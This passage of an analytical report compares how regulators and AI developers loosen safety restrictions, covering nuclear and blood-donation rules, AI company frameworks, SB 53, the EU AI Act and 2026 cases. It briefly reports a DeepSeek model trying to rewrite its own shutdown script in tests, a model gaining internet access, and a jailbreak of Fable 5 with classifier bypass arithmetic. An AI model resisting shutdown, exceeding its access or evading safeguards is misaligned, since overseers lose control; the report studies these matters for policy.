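The method depends on a good risk model, and the guide acknowledges that the model omits some risks, such as the effects of a badly run organization. Reactor engineers have decades of data on how often pumps and diesel generators fail. AI developers have no comparable data on how people might misuse an AI model, so they can't use the NRC's numbers, but they can follow the rest of the procedure, including the requirement to offer a safeguard in return and to test whether the conclusion holds under a less favorable assumption.

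### What the reforms of 2025 and 2026 change

In May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to carry out a "wholesale revision" of its regulations. Regulatory Guide 1.174 seems to have stayed in use so far, since the NRC's independent expert panel referred to the 2018 version in July 2026 when describing how staff review requests. In June 2026 the NRC's *Guidance for Technology-Inclusive Risk-Informed Change Evaluation* (2026) added a separate method for plants that use a newer approach to licensing.

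The larger change is still a proposal. Operators can already make some changes without asking, provided these cause no "more than minimal increase" in the frequency of accidents or the likelihood of malfunctions. The NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*, published in July 2026, would let them use risk calculations to show that a change meets this test. The panel's letter, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards' *Proposed Rulemaking on Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* (2026), gives the limits. A change could add less than 5 × 10⁻⁷ to the core damage frequency and less than 5 × 10⁻⁸ to the large early release frequency, half of what the guide calls very small. The plant's totals for these two frequencies would have to stay below the usual ceilings of 10⁻⁴ and 10⁻⁵.

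The ceilings matter more than the limits on each change. The plant in the example, at 4 × 10⁻⁵, could make about 120 changes that each raised its risk by nearly the maximum allowed before it reached 10⁻⁴. Its risk would then be two and a half times what it was, and none of the changes would have needed the NRC's advance approval. No operator is likely to go that far, and many changes reduce risk, but the ceiling would allow an increase of that size.

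The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards generally supported the proposal. It pointed out that operators would get detailed guidance on the numbers but little on how to judge whether defense in depth and safety margins are still adequate. NRC staff currently check those judgments, and the committee recommended that the staff audit the first changes that operators approve for themselves.

The NRC's chairman said in July that he was aiming for the commission to review the final rule around the end of 2026 or early 2027, according to Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul*. Meanwhile, the outside checks are getting weaker. A rule published in November 2026 narrows the work of the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) and drops the provision for sending it license amendments, as The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum*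 (2026) reports. That rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the NRC receives significant objections. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May that the people leaving the agency were its most senior and experienced, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*.

Letting operators approve tiny changes can be sensible, since it frees reviewers for the large ones. It is safe only if somebody competent still has time to check a sample of the tiny ones.

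### Blood donation by gay and bisexual men

American blood banks refused gay and bisexual men for thirty years and then admitted them in three steps. The ban responded to a known harm, the spread of HIV through donated blood. The Institute of Medicine's *HIV and the Blood Supply* (1995) found that HIV had infected more than half of the 16,000 Americans with hemophilia and over 12,000 transfusion recipients. It criticized officials for acting too slowly in the early 1980s. In 1985 the FDA told blood banks to turn away any man who had had sex with another man, even once, since 1977. A test for HIV arrived the same year, but it missed infections in their first weeks.

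Beginning in 1999, blood banks added a test for the virus's genetic material that misses infections only in about their first ten days, but the ban stayed in place. In 2000 an FDA advisory panel voted seven to six against replacing it with a five-year wait. In 2006 the Red Cross and the two main blood-bank associations told the FDA that the ban was "medically and scientifically unwarranted" and proposed a wait of twelve months. In 2010 a government committee called the policy suboptimal, asked for more research, and voted nine to six to keep it.

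By then the rules were hard to defend as a set. A man who had slept with a woman he knew to be HIV-positive had to wait a year to give blood, while a man who had slept with another man once, in 1978, was barred for life, however many times he had since tested negative.

The FDA's most useful evidence for its 2015 twelve-month wait came from Australia, which had introduced the same wait between 1996 and 2000. In a 2010 paper, Clive Seed and colleagues compared the five years before the Australian change with the five years after it. They found 24 HIV-positive donations among about 4.0 million before and 24 among about 5.0 million after. Nobody knew whether American donors would follow the new rule as well as Australians had, or whether a wait shorter than a year would be safe.

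The FDA helped set up a system that monitored infections in more than half of the American blood supply and began collecting data before blood banks introduced the new rule. Using these data, Eduard Grebe and colleagues estimated in 2020 that first-time donors had 2.62 new HIV infections per 100,000 person-years before the change and 2.85 after it, a difference that was not statistically significant. They estimated the remaining risk of HIV from a transfusion at about one in three million.

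That is reassuring, but less conclusive than it sounds. The 95% intervals ran from about 1.5 to 3.9 before the change and from about 2.0 to 3.9 after it. By a rough calculation, a rise of more than half is compatible with the data. Even then, the risk to any one patient would have remained tiny, which is a better argument for the change than the lack of a significant difference.

In the first weeks of the COVID-19 pandemic, the Red Cross lost about 86,000 donations because hosts canceled blood drives. In April 2020, the FDA cut the wait to three months, with immediate effect, and invited comments afterwards. England and Scotland had used a three-month wait since late 2017 and Canada since 2019, and three months is still about nine times as long as the period in which the test can miss an HIV infection. The evidence was therefore fairly good, but the shortage determined the timing. No published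 analysis appears to have found a rise in HIV among donors under this rule, although the pandemic also changed who gave blood, which makes comparisons with earlier years less reliable.

Since May 2023 the FDA has recommended assessing blood donors individually, by asking everyone the same questions. Anyone who has had anal sex in the past three months, and has also had a new partner or more than one partner in that time, waits three months to give blood. A gay man in a long-term relationship can donate, while some heterosexual people who could donate before have to wait. The rule is therefore more precise as well as looser. People who take drugs to prevent HIV also have to wait, because the drugs can prevent tests from detecting an early infection.

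Britain had switched to a similar system in 2021, and the FDA had funded a study of gay and bisexual men in eight American cities. The main unknown was whether donors would answer such personal questions honestly. Monitoring continues, but HIV is so rare among donors that the first two or three years of data can rule out only a large rise.

### Did the change come too slowly?

Critics say the FDA kept a needless restriction for years after the science had changed, losing donated blood and demeaning the men it excluded. The American Medical Association called the ban discriminatory in 2013 and said that sound science did not support it. The Williams Institute, a research center at the University of California, Los Angeles, estimated in 2014 that a twelve-month wait would add about 317,000 pints of blood a year. At that rate, the blood supply lost about 2.9 million pints in the nine years between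 the blood banks' proposal and the FDA's decision. The true loss was probably smaller, because the institute assumed that newly eligible men would give blood as often as other men do.

The defenders of caution also had reasonable arguments. Patients who need blood can't avoid the risk, and one official misjudgment had already harmed people with hemophilia. Men who have sex with men accounted for roughly two-thirds of new HIV infections in the United States. Tests also can't detect a virus that nobody has discovered yet, as was the case with HIV in 1981.

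These arguments support some waiting period, but they don't explain a lifetime ban for a man whose last such contact was decades ago. The critics were right about the years after 2006. The FDA could have started monitoring then and tried a twelve-month wait, as Australia had already done. It lacked American evidence largely because it had not set up a system to collect it, and Japan lost its dispute over fruit testing for the same fault. Once the agency had a monitoring system, it moved from a twelve-month wait to individual assessment in less than eight years.

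### Rules for the people who decide

A partial relaxation can still go wrong if the people in charge of it explain away bad results, so an institution also needs rules for itself.

The regulator should write down, before the data arrive, what result would justify the next step and what result would end the experiment. The NRC's limits were in place long before any particular operator asked for longer repairs. The FDA, by contrast, does not appear to have announced how large a rise in HIV would bring back the lifetime ban. If the monitoring had found a rise of 40%, both sides could have claimed that it supported them.

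Someone other than the person who proposed the change should judge the results, ideally an outside regulator. A company without one can appoint someone whose pay and promotion don't depend on the product, and give that person the power to reject the change.

Dissenters should be able to put their objections on record, and those objections have to reach whoever makes the decision. The Rogers Commission found that the officials who gave final approval for the Challenger launch did not know that Thiokol's engineers had first advised against it. It also helps to ask dissenters what they expect to go wrong and how soon, so that the institution can recognize the problem if it appears and has a reason to worry less if nothing has happened by the time they predicted.

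A limited change can include *reversal triggers*, which are observations, named in advance, that require the restriction to be restored. Each trigger needs a person responsible for acting on it and a deadline. For example, a trigger might read, "If the gauges record six overload warnings in a month, the county engineer restores the ten-tonne limit within 24 hours, and only the full council can lift it again." NASA's 1985 bar on shuttle launches lacked this last safeguard, because the manager who imposed it could also waive it.

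Choosing the number again means weighing the two errors. Suppose a sound bridge randomly produces an average of two warnings a month. A trigger of six warnings in a month would go off by chance about once every five years. If the true rate doubled to four a month, that trigger would take nearly five months on average to go off. A trigger of five would take less than three months, but would produce a false alarm about every nineteen months. The lower number is better if a false alarm only means a few weeks of detours.

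Even without an alarm, the institution should set a date for a review and decide who will collect the evidence for it. In *Planned Adaptation in Risk Regulation* (2010), Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen searched American health, safety and environmental regulation for programs that both committed to revising their rules and took steps to produce the knowledge needed to do so. They found only a handful. One was the Environmental Protection Agency's regulation of fine particles in the air, the soot covered by its disputed 2024 rule. The law requires the agency to review such limits every five years, and Congress paid for research between reviews.

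A review date achieves little without new evidence, because people will repeat the arguments they made last time. If the relaxation continues by default when nobody holds the review, its supporters have a reason to let the date pass. Having it lapse instead gives them a reason to collect the data and turn up.

### How small changes add up

Suppose an institution makes five changes and checks each time that the new one adds no more than 10% to the current risk. All five can pass and still raise the risk to 1.1⁵, or about 1.61, times its original level, because each 10% limit is relative to a risk that includes the earlier increases.

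| Change | Increase over the previous level | Increase over the original level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 21% |
| 3 | 10% | 33% |
| 4 | 10% | 46% |
| 5 | 10% | 61% |

Nobody decided to accept 61% more risk, and perhaps nobody would have. Shuttle engineers gradually accepted more risk from the O-rings in much the same way. An institution can prevent this by measuring every change against the original baseline and limiting the total increase. With a limit of 15%, the institution would have stopped at the second change.

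Limiting each change doesn't limit the total increase in risk, even if the institution calculates the limit from the original level. Five increases of 10% of the original risk add up to 50%. The NRC therefore requires operators to track the combined effect of their changes and to report any earlier ones that their risk model doesn't yet include. It also restricts trading one risk for another. An operator that combines several changes in one request may not offset a higher risk from a fairly common fault with a lower risk from rare events such as earthquakes.

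Comparing with the original level also makes harm easier to detect. A monitoring system that can only detect a rise of 50% or more would miss all five changes if it compared each period with the one before, but it would detect the total rise if it compared the last period with the original level. For the same reason, anyone judging the 2023 blood rules should compare infections with those of 2015 and 2016, when the lifetime ban was still in practice, as well as with those of 2022.

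Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) argue in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* that a chatbot might give someone a hundred acceptable answers that together make other points of view harder to consider, and that a safety test of single answers would not detect this. They present this as something to investigate and don't claim that it usually happens. Still, a developer that loosens a filter topic by topic should test each topic separately and also test what a user could assemble from all the newly allowed answers.

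Changing the baseline is sometimes justified. If the council replaces the beams, for example, the old bridge's risk is no longer a useful comparison. But a new baseline removes all the earlier increases from the record, so the institution should treat the change as a separate relaxation, support it with its own evidence, and announce it.

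## What AI company policies and AI laws say about loosening limits

An American nuclear operator that wants to loosen a rule can look up how much extra risk the NRC will consider and what evidence it expects. AI developers have no guidance that specific. Their safety frameworks cover when to add a safeguard in much more detail than when to take one away.

### Adding safeguards and removing them

In December 2023, the beta version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* allowed the company to release a model only if its risk score was "medium" or below with safeguards in place, and to develop it further only if the score was "high" or below. These limits applied regardless of what competitors did.

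OpenAI's current *Preparedness Framework* replaced the earlier version in April 2025. It aims to prevent *severe harm*, meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. A model rated High needs safeguards before release, and a model rated Critical also needs them during development. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees, reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leaders then decide, and its board can reverse their decision.

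OpenAI adds safeguards before it has proof of danger. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on August 7 that the company could not rule out that its coming model, Astra, met the Critical threshold in cybersecurity. Constantin reports that new monitoring covered all of Astra's work with tools from that day. More than three weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model met the threshold.

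The framework has no matching standard for deciding to stop treating a model as High. Suppose OpenAI treats a model as High because it can't rule the rating out, and better tests then indicate an 80% chance that the model is not High. The safeguards stay if the company still has to rule the rating out, but go if it only has to show that the rating is probably wrong. Keeping the stricter standard would be more consistent, since the doubt that justified the safeguards is smaller but hasn't gone away.

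OpenAI does have explicit conditions for one kind of loosening. If another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may adjust its own requirements, but it has promised to do four things:

1. Rigorously confirm that the risks in the world have actually changed.
2. Acknowledge publicly that it is making an adjustment.
3. Assess that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
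4. Keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

These conditions are unusually specific for a company policy, and they rule out a silent change. But OpenAI makes the assessment itself, the policy doesn't quantify "meaningfully", and the clause doesn't require the company to restore its safeguards if the rival later improves. The definition of severe harm also excludes some deadly attacks. If an adjustment made an attack killing 200 people more likely, that would not count against the adjustment, because 200 deaths fall short of "thousands". OpenAI notes that its other safety measures address many smaller harms, but this test doesn't include them.

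Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause when it appeared, and of OpenAI's decision in the same revision to make disinformation testing voluntary.

The new version of the framework that OpenAI promised in August 2026 does not appear to have come out by early December. On September 1, the company still linked to the April 2025 version as the one it was applying to Astra. In a November 18 blog post, OpenAI described reviewing safety before each stage of a model's development and release, and using *safety cases*, structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The post helps show OpenAI's current practice, but it does not replace the framework's conditions.

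The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also relies on safety cases. It lists "critical capability levels" at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Once a model reaches one, the company prepares a safety case, which an internal governance body must find adequate before general release. The company can revise both the safeguards and the case afterwards. Removing a safeguard should therefore require a new safety case that doesn't rely on it, but the framework sets no separate test for removal and no numerical limit on the increase in risk. It also presents some protections as recommendations to the whole industry, because they achieve much less if only one company adopts them.

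### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards were inadequate for their abilities. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026. The company now commits to delaying a dangerous model only while it believes it has a significant lead over its competitors.

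Anthropic's main reason was that if one careful developer paused while others continued with weaker protections, the world could become less safe, because the least careful companies would then determine how fast AI advanced. It also found that it often could not tell from its tests whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. Governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped. It also thought that a single company might be unable to provide some of the strongest protections, such as security against the most capable state hackers.

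Anthropic has replaced its commitment to pause with a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets goals for better safeguards, and regular Risk Reports on the dangers of its models. The goals are not binding in the way that commitment was.

The argument about the least careful companies is serious, because a year-long pause by Anthropic would protect nobody if its customers all moved to a developer with no safeguards. But the new condition is weakest when companies are most tempted to neglect safety. If three developers are equally advanced, none has a significant lead, so a rule like Anthropic's would let all three continue, however dangerous they believed their models to be. Each company also judges for itself whether it has a lead, and one that wants to continue has a reason to conclude that its competitors are close.

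Inconclusive tests are a weaker reason for dropping the promise, because Anthropic could instead have said how much doubt would trigger a pause. But a strict rule, such as pausing whenever it could not rule out a catastrophe, might have stopped its work indefinitely, since its tests seldom ruled anything out.

Anthropic has slowed down voluntarily since its commitment to do so ended. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai, reports that Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January to gain time for safety work. But competitors, customers and governments can't rely on voluntary delays, and a competitor deciding whether to slow down needs to know what Anthropic will do next time.

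Anthropic openly dropped the commitment, which was itself a relaxation. It argued that stopping alone would prevent little harm, so its case depended mainly on what other developers would do. It did not claim to have shown that continuing would be safe.

### DeepSeek's conditions for public downloads

The Chinese developer DeepSeek publishes the weights of its models under a licence that lets people use them for almost anything. On December 3, 2026, it published a policy on when it will hold weights back. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the company now approves online services and downloads separately, so it can offer a model on its website without offering it for download. This makes sense because DeepSeek can shut down an online service but can't take back weights it has published.

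DeepSeek compares each model with other companies' models and places it in one of three tiers, with separate ratings for cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control. A model with mediocre overall scores could still be the most dangerous in a single field.

| Tier | How the model compares in that field | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
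|---|---|---|
| L1 | Weaker than the strongest model that people can already download | The standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least as strong as that model, but weaker than the leading closed models | An analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, measures to reduce the risk, and approval by its ethics committee |
| L3 | At least as strong as the leading closed models | The committee's approval, and a red-line analysis that shows a documented safety margin |

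In DeepSeek's policy, a *red line* is a level of risk that the company will not accept, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after precautions. If the company may release a model for download, it tests the model without the filters that protect its online service, because those filters don't come with the weights. ChinaTechNews reports that in an outside evaluation by Concordia AI, about a week before the policy appeared, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters and in 12% with them.

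Unlike most of the American policies, DeepSeek's policy sets a standard for lifting a limit on L3 models. The weights stay private unless the analysis shows a margin, so inconclusive evidence leaves the restriction in place. TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that the margin must be "sufficient", but DeepSeek gives no figure. Actualno's *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността* reports that the company bases its red lines mainly on expert judgment and a young international discussion.

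If the remaining risk is too high, DeepSeek can postpone the release, choose a different version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing the ability is often the best option when it works, because the public still gets the rest of the model. Actualno reports that Alibaba and Tencent had already released advanced models with reduced ability to attack computer systems.

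DeepSeek's ethics committee has at least seven members, from teams including management, safety, law, product and operations, and it invites outside experts when necessary. The company also keeps the people who test models separate from those who manage releases. That helps, but the committee still consists mostly of employees, some of whom presumably want the model to ship. 刘 doubts whether companies will keep their own safety promises when these conflict with their commercial interests.

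Outsiders will have trouble checking DeepSeek's safety margin. With each new model, the company will release a statement of the risks it evaluated and its reasons for publishing, but it has not promised to release the full analysis behind the margin. The statement will tell readers that a margin exists, but not how wide it is or how DeepSeek measured it.

### What California and the EU require

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to follow their published safety frameworks and review them at least once a year. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

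SB 53 does not set a standard that the justification has to meet. A developer doesn't have to show that the change is safe, and no official has to approve it. The developer could justify the change by saying that its competitors have weaker rules, provided that it makes no materially false or misleading statement about the risk. The law resembles the American duty to explain a change of policy, but without a judge who can reject a bad explanation. Its main effect is to let critics compare the two versions and see what was removed.

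A developer also has up to 30 days to disclose the change outside the company. The duty applies to modifications, so a developer can avoid it by claiming, as OpenAI did over GPT-5.3-Codex, that it is only clarifying what the text always meant.

Which document the law covers also matters. Besides the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI has published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the EU. OpenAI says the Preparedness Framework includes practices that go beyond the law, and the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently. SB 53's definition covers a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than a billion dollars' worth of damage, a threshold far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm. If the law binds OpenAI to follow the governance document, the company might be able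 to loosen a promise that appears only in the Preparedness Framework without having to give California a justification, though no court appears to have decided this.

The EU's AI Act has a much stricter test. It lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, such as sorting job applications or deciding who gets a loan, and imposes extra duties on the companies that supply or use such systems. Under Article 7(3), the European Commission can remove a use from the list only if both of these are true:

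- The systems no longer pose any significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights.
- Removing them does not reduce the overall level of protection under EU law.

The Commission has to consider, among other things, how much harm the systems have already done, whether people can reverse their effects, and how large the benefits are. The European Parliament or the member states' governments can block the change.

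The condition about overall protection works like the FAA's equivalent level of safety. A large benefit can't justify even a small loss of protection, so the formula that compares *H* with *B* does not apply. Read literally, the condition is met only if some other law gives the same protection or the high-risk rules were protecting nobody. This makes it unlikely that a restriction will be wrongly relaxed, but it could keep a needless one on the list for a long time.

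Adding a use to the list takes different evidence, because the Commission has to find that it poses at least as much risk as the uses already there. If a kind of software poses a significant risk, but less than the other uses on the list, the Commission can neither add it nor remove it. Its status then depends on whether it was already listed, much as equiprobabilism favors whichever side is in possession. This rule also makes a mistaken removal harder to correct, because a use that turns out to be moderately dangerous might not qualify for the list again.

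A single supplier can avoid the high-risk rules more easily. If it concludes that its own system poses no significant risk, for instance because the system only does a narrow clerical task, it can document its reasons and treat the system as not high-risk. This exemption is closer to a waiver, although the supplier itself decides whether it qualifies.

### When marginal risk is the right measure

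OpenAI's rival clause, DeepSeek's tiers and Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pause all depend on *marginal risk*, the risk an action adds beyond what would exist without it. If anyone can already download a model that writes convincing scam emails, a company that stops its own model from writing them may only be sending scammers elsewhere.

The reasoning is sound within limits, and the threshold formula already follows it by counting only added harm in *H*. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI sensibly applies the same reasoning by exempting a model from its security requirements if the model is less capable than one whose weights are already public. A thief would gain very little by stealing the weaker model.

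Developers often forget that a new model also adds less benefit if a rival already offers everything it can do. Suppose *H* would be 99 and *B* would be 1 if nobody else offered the capability. If the rival's product provides 90% of both, *H* drops to 9.9 and *B* to 0.1, and the threshold is still 0.99. A company that dismisses the harm because criminals have alternatives can't then count the full benefit to scientists who have the same alternatives.

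A competitor's looser product can reduce the benefit of a safety filter without reducing its burden on legitimate users. For example, a criminal may be willing to use a badly secured product from an unknown supplier, while a hospital can't. A strict filter at a careful company would then inconvenience the hospital and hardly affect the criminal. This is the best defense of clauses like OpenAI's, and it requires evidence about which users actually switch.

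Such clauses can also be defended on grounds of honesty. A company that publishes its conditions in advance gives critics more to hold it to than one that promises never to loosen its limits and then abandons the promise under commercial pressure. Anthropic's October 2024 policy had a similar clause, which allowed the company to lower its safeguards if a rival had passed, or was about to pass, a dangerous threshold without equivalent protection. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. OpenAI's clause is better in one respect, because it requires an actual release, while Anthropic's allowed the company to act on a forecast.

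### When every developer is someone else's baseline

Suppose two companies are each holding back the weights of equally capable models. The first release will do 100 units of harm, because criminals can then use the model freely, and the second will add only 5. Each release brings 20 units of benefit to that company's own customers.

If one company has already published, the other can correctly say that publishing too would add 5 units of harm and 20 of benefit. If neither has published, both should wait, since going first would do 100 units of harm for 20 of benefit. The trouble starts when each company tries to predict the other. Let *q* be the probability that the rival will publish anyway. The expected harm from publishing is

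5*q* + 100(1 − *q*) = 100 − 95*q*

This is less than 20 only if *q* is above about 0.84. A company that sees a 60% chance of its rival publishing should therefore still wait. But if a rumor raises both companies' estimates to 90%, both publish, and both believe that events have proved them right. Together they cause 105 units of harm and 40 of benefit. Each company puts its own contribution to the harm at only 5 units, so neither takes responsibility for the remaining 95.

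The example assumes that both companies care about the total harm. If they care only about their own customers, each publishes no matter what the other does.

Even a correct prediction that a rival would publish doesn't fully excuse publishing first. If the rival would have published in six months, publishing today brings the harm forward by six months and gives defenders that much less time to fix the software flaws that the model can find.

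DeepSeek's tiers show how a baseline can move without anyone deciding to accept more risk. Suppose one number could measure a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, and a DeepSeek model scores 80.

| Date | Strongest downloadable model | Leading closed model | Tier of DeepSeek's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 60 | 80 | L3 |
| July | 60 | 90 | L2 |
| December | 85 | 95 | L1 |

The DeepSeek model is equally dangerous in all three months. The drop to L1 in December is reasonable if the new downloadable model is a substitute. The drop to L2 in July is much harder to defend, because nobody has gained a stronger model they can run without filters. A better closed model may help defenders, but its provider can monitor attackers and ban them.

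DeepSeek limits this problem by requiring a red-line analysis at L2 as well. If the red lines stay fixed, improvements in closed models can't justify publishing a model that crosses one. But L1 models don't need that analysis, so a single reckless release by any company lowers the requirements for every weaker model that follows. DeepSeek could fix this by applying its red lines at every tier.

OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rival also limits how far it can lower its protections, but that limit depends on how careful the least careful developer is. If a rival's system answers 50% of dangerous requests and OpenAI's answers 10%, OpenAI could let its share rise to 40% and still be more protective, although its system would then answer four times as many. Only the condition about overall risk would prevent this, and OpenAI decides whether it has met that condition.

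Shared rules would remove much of the difficulty by keeping cautious companies from losing out to careless ones. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) describes an essay OpenAI published on November 30, which proposes that developers show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. OpenAI wrote that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, and that its pause in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage. The essay also proposes letting limits on AI change as confidence in safety techniques grows. This is a reasonable principle for loosening limits, but it needs to specify how much confidence is enough and who has to have it.

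### What evidence of a substitute should include

A developer that relies on marginal risk is making a factual claim about other people's products, and it can test that claim. Four questions cover most of it:

1. **Is the substitute available now?** An announcement or a rumor isn't enough. If the developer relies on a forecast, it should state the probability and count the harm from acting earlier.
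2. **Can the same people get it?** A rival's model that only vetted laboratories can use is no substitute for one that anyone can download. Price, equipment and the skill needed to run it matter too.
3. **Is it as useful for the dangerous task?** The developer should give both products to the same testers and run a non-inferiority test, with a margin chosen beforehand, to check that its own product isn't much more useful.
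4. **Will it remain available?** A rival can add a filter to an online service next week. A developer that loosened its own filter because of that service should name the rival's correction as a reversal trigger. If it has published its weights instead, it can't undo the change.

A developer that wants to call a rival's model dangerous usually can't get the evidence from the rival's own documents. Actualno cites an analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which found published safety test results for only 3.6% of 857 models from nine leading Chinese developers, or about 31 models. A lack of published results doesn't mean that a model is unsafe, so a developer making that claim has to test the model.

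The developer should then publish its evidence in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the comparison, leaving out instructions that would help an attacker. The rival will have good reason to point out mistakes. If the evidence leaves real doubt about whether a substitute exists, the developer should count at least part of the harm as its own. Otherwise it would be treating doubt about the rival's product as evidence of safety.

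### The rules compared

The table gives each document's conditions for loosening. For OpenAI it covers the rival clause, and for DeepSeek the publication of L3 weights.

| Document | Who bears the burden | Standard for loosening | Who decides | What the public sees | How a mistake is undone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | No meaningful increase in the overall risk of severe harm, and safeguards still stronger than the rival's | OpenAI's leaders, subject to its board | An acknowledgment of the change and information to support it | No rule for restoring safeguards |
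| Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 | Nobody, if Anthropic has no significant lead; otherwise Anthropic | With a lead, a strong case that the risk is under control; without one, no fixed standard | Anthropic | Risk Reports and a safety roadmap | No automatic trigger for a pause |
| Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework | Google DeepMind, through its safety case | An adequate safety case for release; no separate test for removing a safeguard | Internal governance bodies | The framework; no duty to publish the full safety case | The company can revise safeguards after release |
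| DeepSeek's risk policy | DeepSeek | A documented safety margin below its red lines | Its ethics committee | The risks evaluated and the reasons for release, but not necessarily the full analysis | Impossible once people have copied the weights |
| EU AI Act, Article 7(3) | The European Commission | No significant risk remains, and overall protection does not fall | The Commission, unless Parliament or the governments object | The legal act that changes the list | The Commission can list the use again if it meets the test for adding one |
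| California's SB 53 | The developer must give a justification | None | The developer | The changed framework and the justification, within 30 days | No rule; the developer can change the framework again |

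## Three AI restrictions loosened in 2026

In June 2026, the US Department of Commerce lifted export controls on two Anthropic models. In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology filter on one of them. In October, OpenAI restarted training that it had paused after a model gained access to the internet. All three restrictions applied to some of the most capable AI models in the world. As far as the public record shows, nobody had set a standard of proof beforehand in any of the three cases.

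For each restriction, this section covers what it was for, who had to prove what, what evidence they had, who checked that evidence, how far the restriction was loosened, what would reverse the change, and what has happened since.

### The export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public, and Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, was for members of Project Glasswing. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*, the program gives organizations that protect critical software time to fix flaws before similar models reach everyone else.

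On June 12 the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using either model. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect immediately and the company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, reports that the government acted after a trusted partner said it had found a *jailbreak* (a way around a model's safeguards) that gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. Anthropic describes the finding more modestly, saying that Amazon's researchers got Fable 5 to identify a number of software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw.

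The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* describes a wider worry in Washington that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models. Repairing the hole in Fable 5's safeguards was enough if the government only wanted to close that hole, but it settles much less if the government wanted to keep the model away from foreign intelligence services, which would look for other holes. The wider worry better explains why the order covered Mythos 5, and why it was aimed at foreigners when an American could have used the same jailbreak. No public statement appears to settle which concern lay behind the order.

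In practice, Anthropic had to satisfy the Commerce Department, but the department never published its criteria and explained its decision only briefly. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote on social media that his department had worked with Anthropic for two weeks to "analyze and approve" Fable 5. In a letter quoted by The Straits Times, he said that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future releases, and report malicious activity. These promises may have made the company easier to trust, but they are not findings about the jailbreak. Anthropic complained that governments have "no agreed-upon standard for when to act", and they also have no standard for when to lift a restriction.

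#### The evidence for lifting them

Anthropic's main argument was about marginal risk. It reported that many less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. All eight models it tried, even Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, could also produce the same demonstration.

This is better evidence than most claims about substitutes, because Anthropic gave the other models the same tasks. But it covers only the tasks that Amazon's researchers chose. We would expect weaker models to match their examples if the jailbreak reached nothing dangerous, but also if the researchers had stopped once they had something that worked. A better test would use the jailbreak to attempt tasks that only Mythos 5 can do. Anthropic says that the jailbreak exposed no such abilities, but it does not describe how it checked.

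The company also trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. An attacker can try more than once, however. If 1% of attempts got through and each attempt was independent of the others, somebody who tried 100 times would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63

Real attempts aren't independent, and a long series of blocked requests may draw attention to an account, since Anthropic also reviews its records for patterns of misuse. The company adds that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. The larger limitation is that the 99% refers to one known technique, so it can't be used to predict how well the classifier would do against a new one.

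Researchers from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tested both the old safeguards and the new ones. Anthropic reports that the researchers found them "extraordinarily strong". CAISI sells no models, so its opinion is the best outside evidence in the case, though it reached the public through Anthropic and without any figures. If the old safeguards were already that strong, it is hard to see why the government needed to take the model away from millions of people, or what the new classifier could add.

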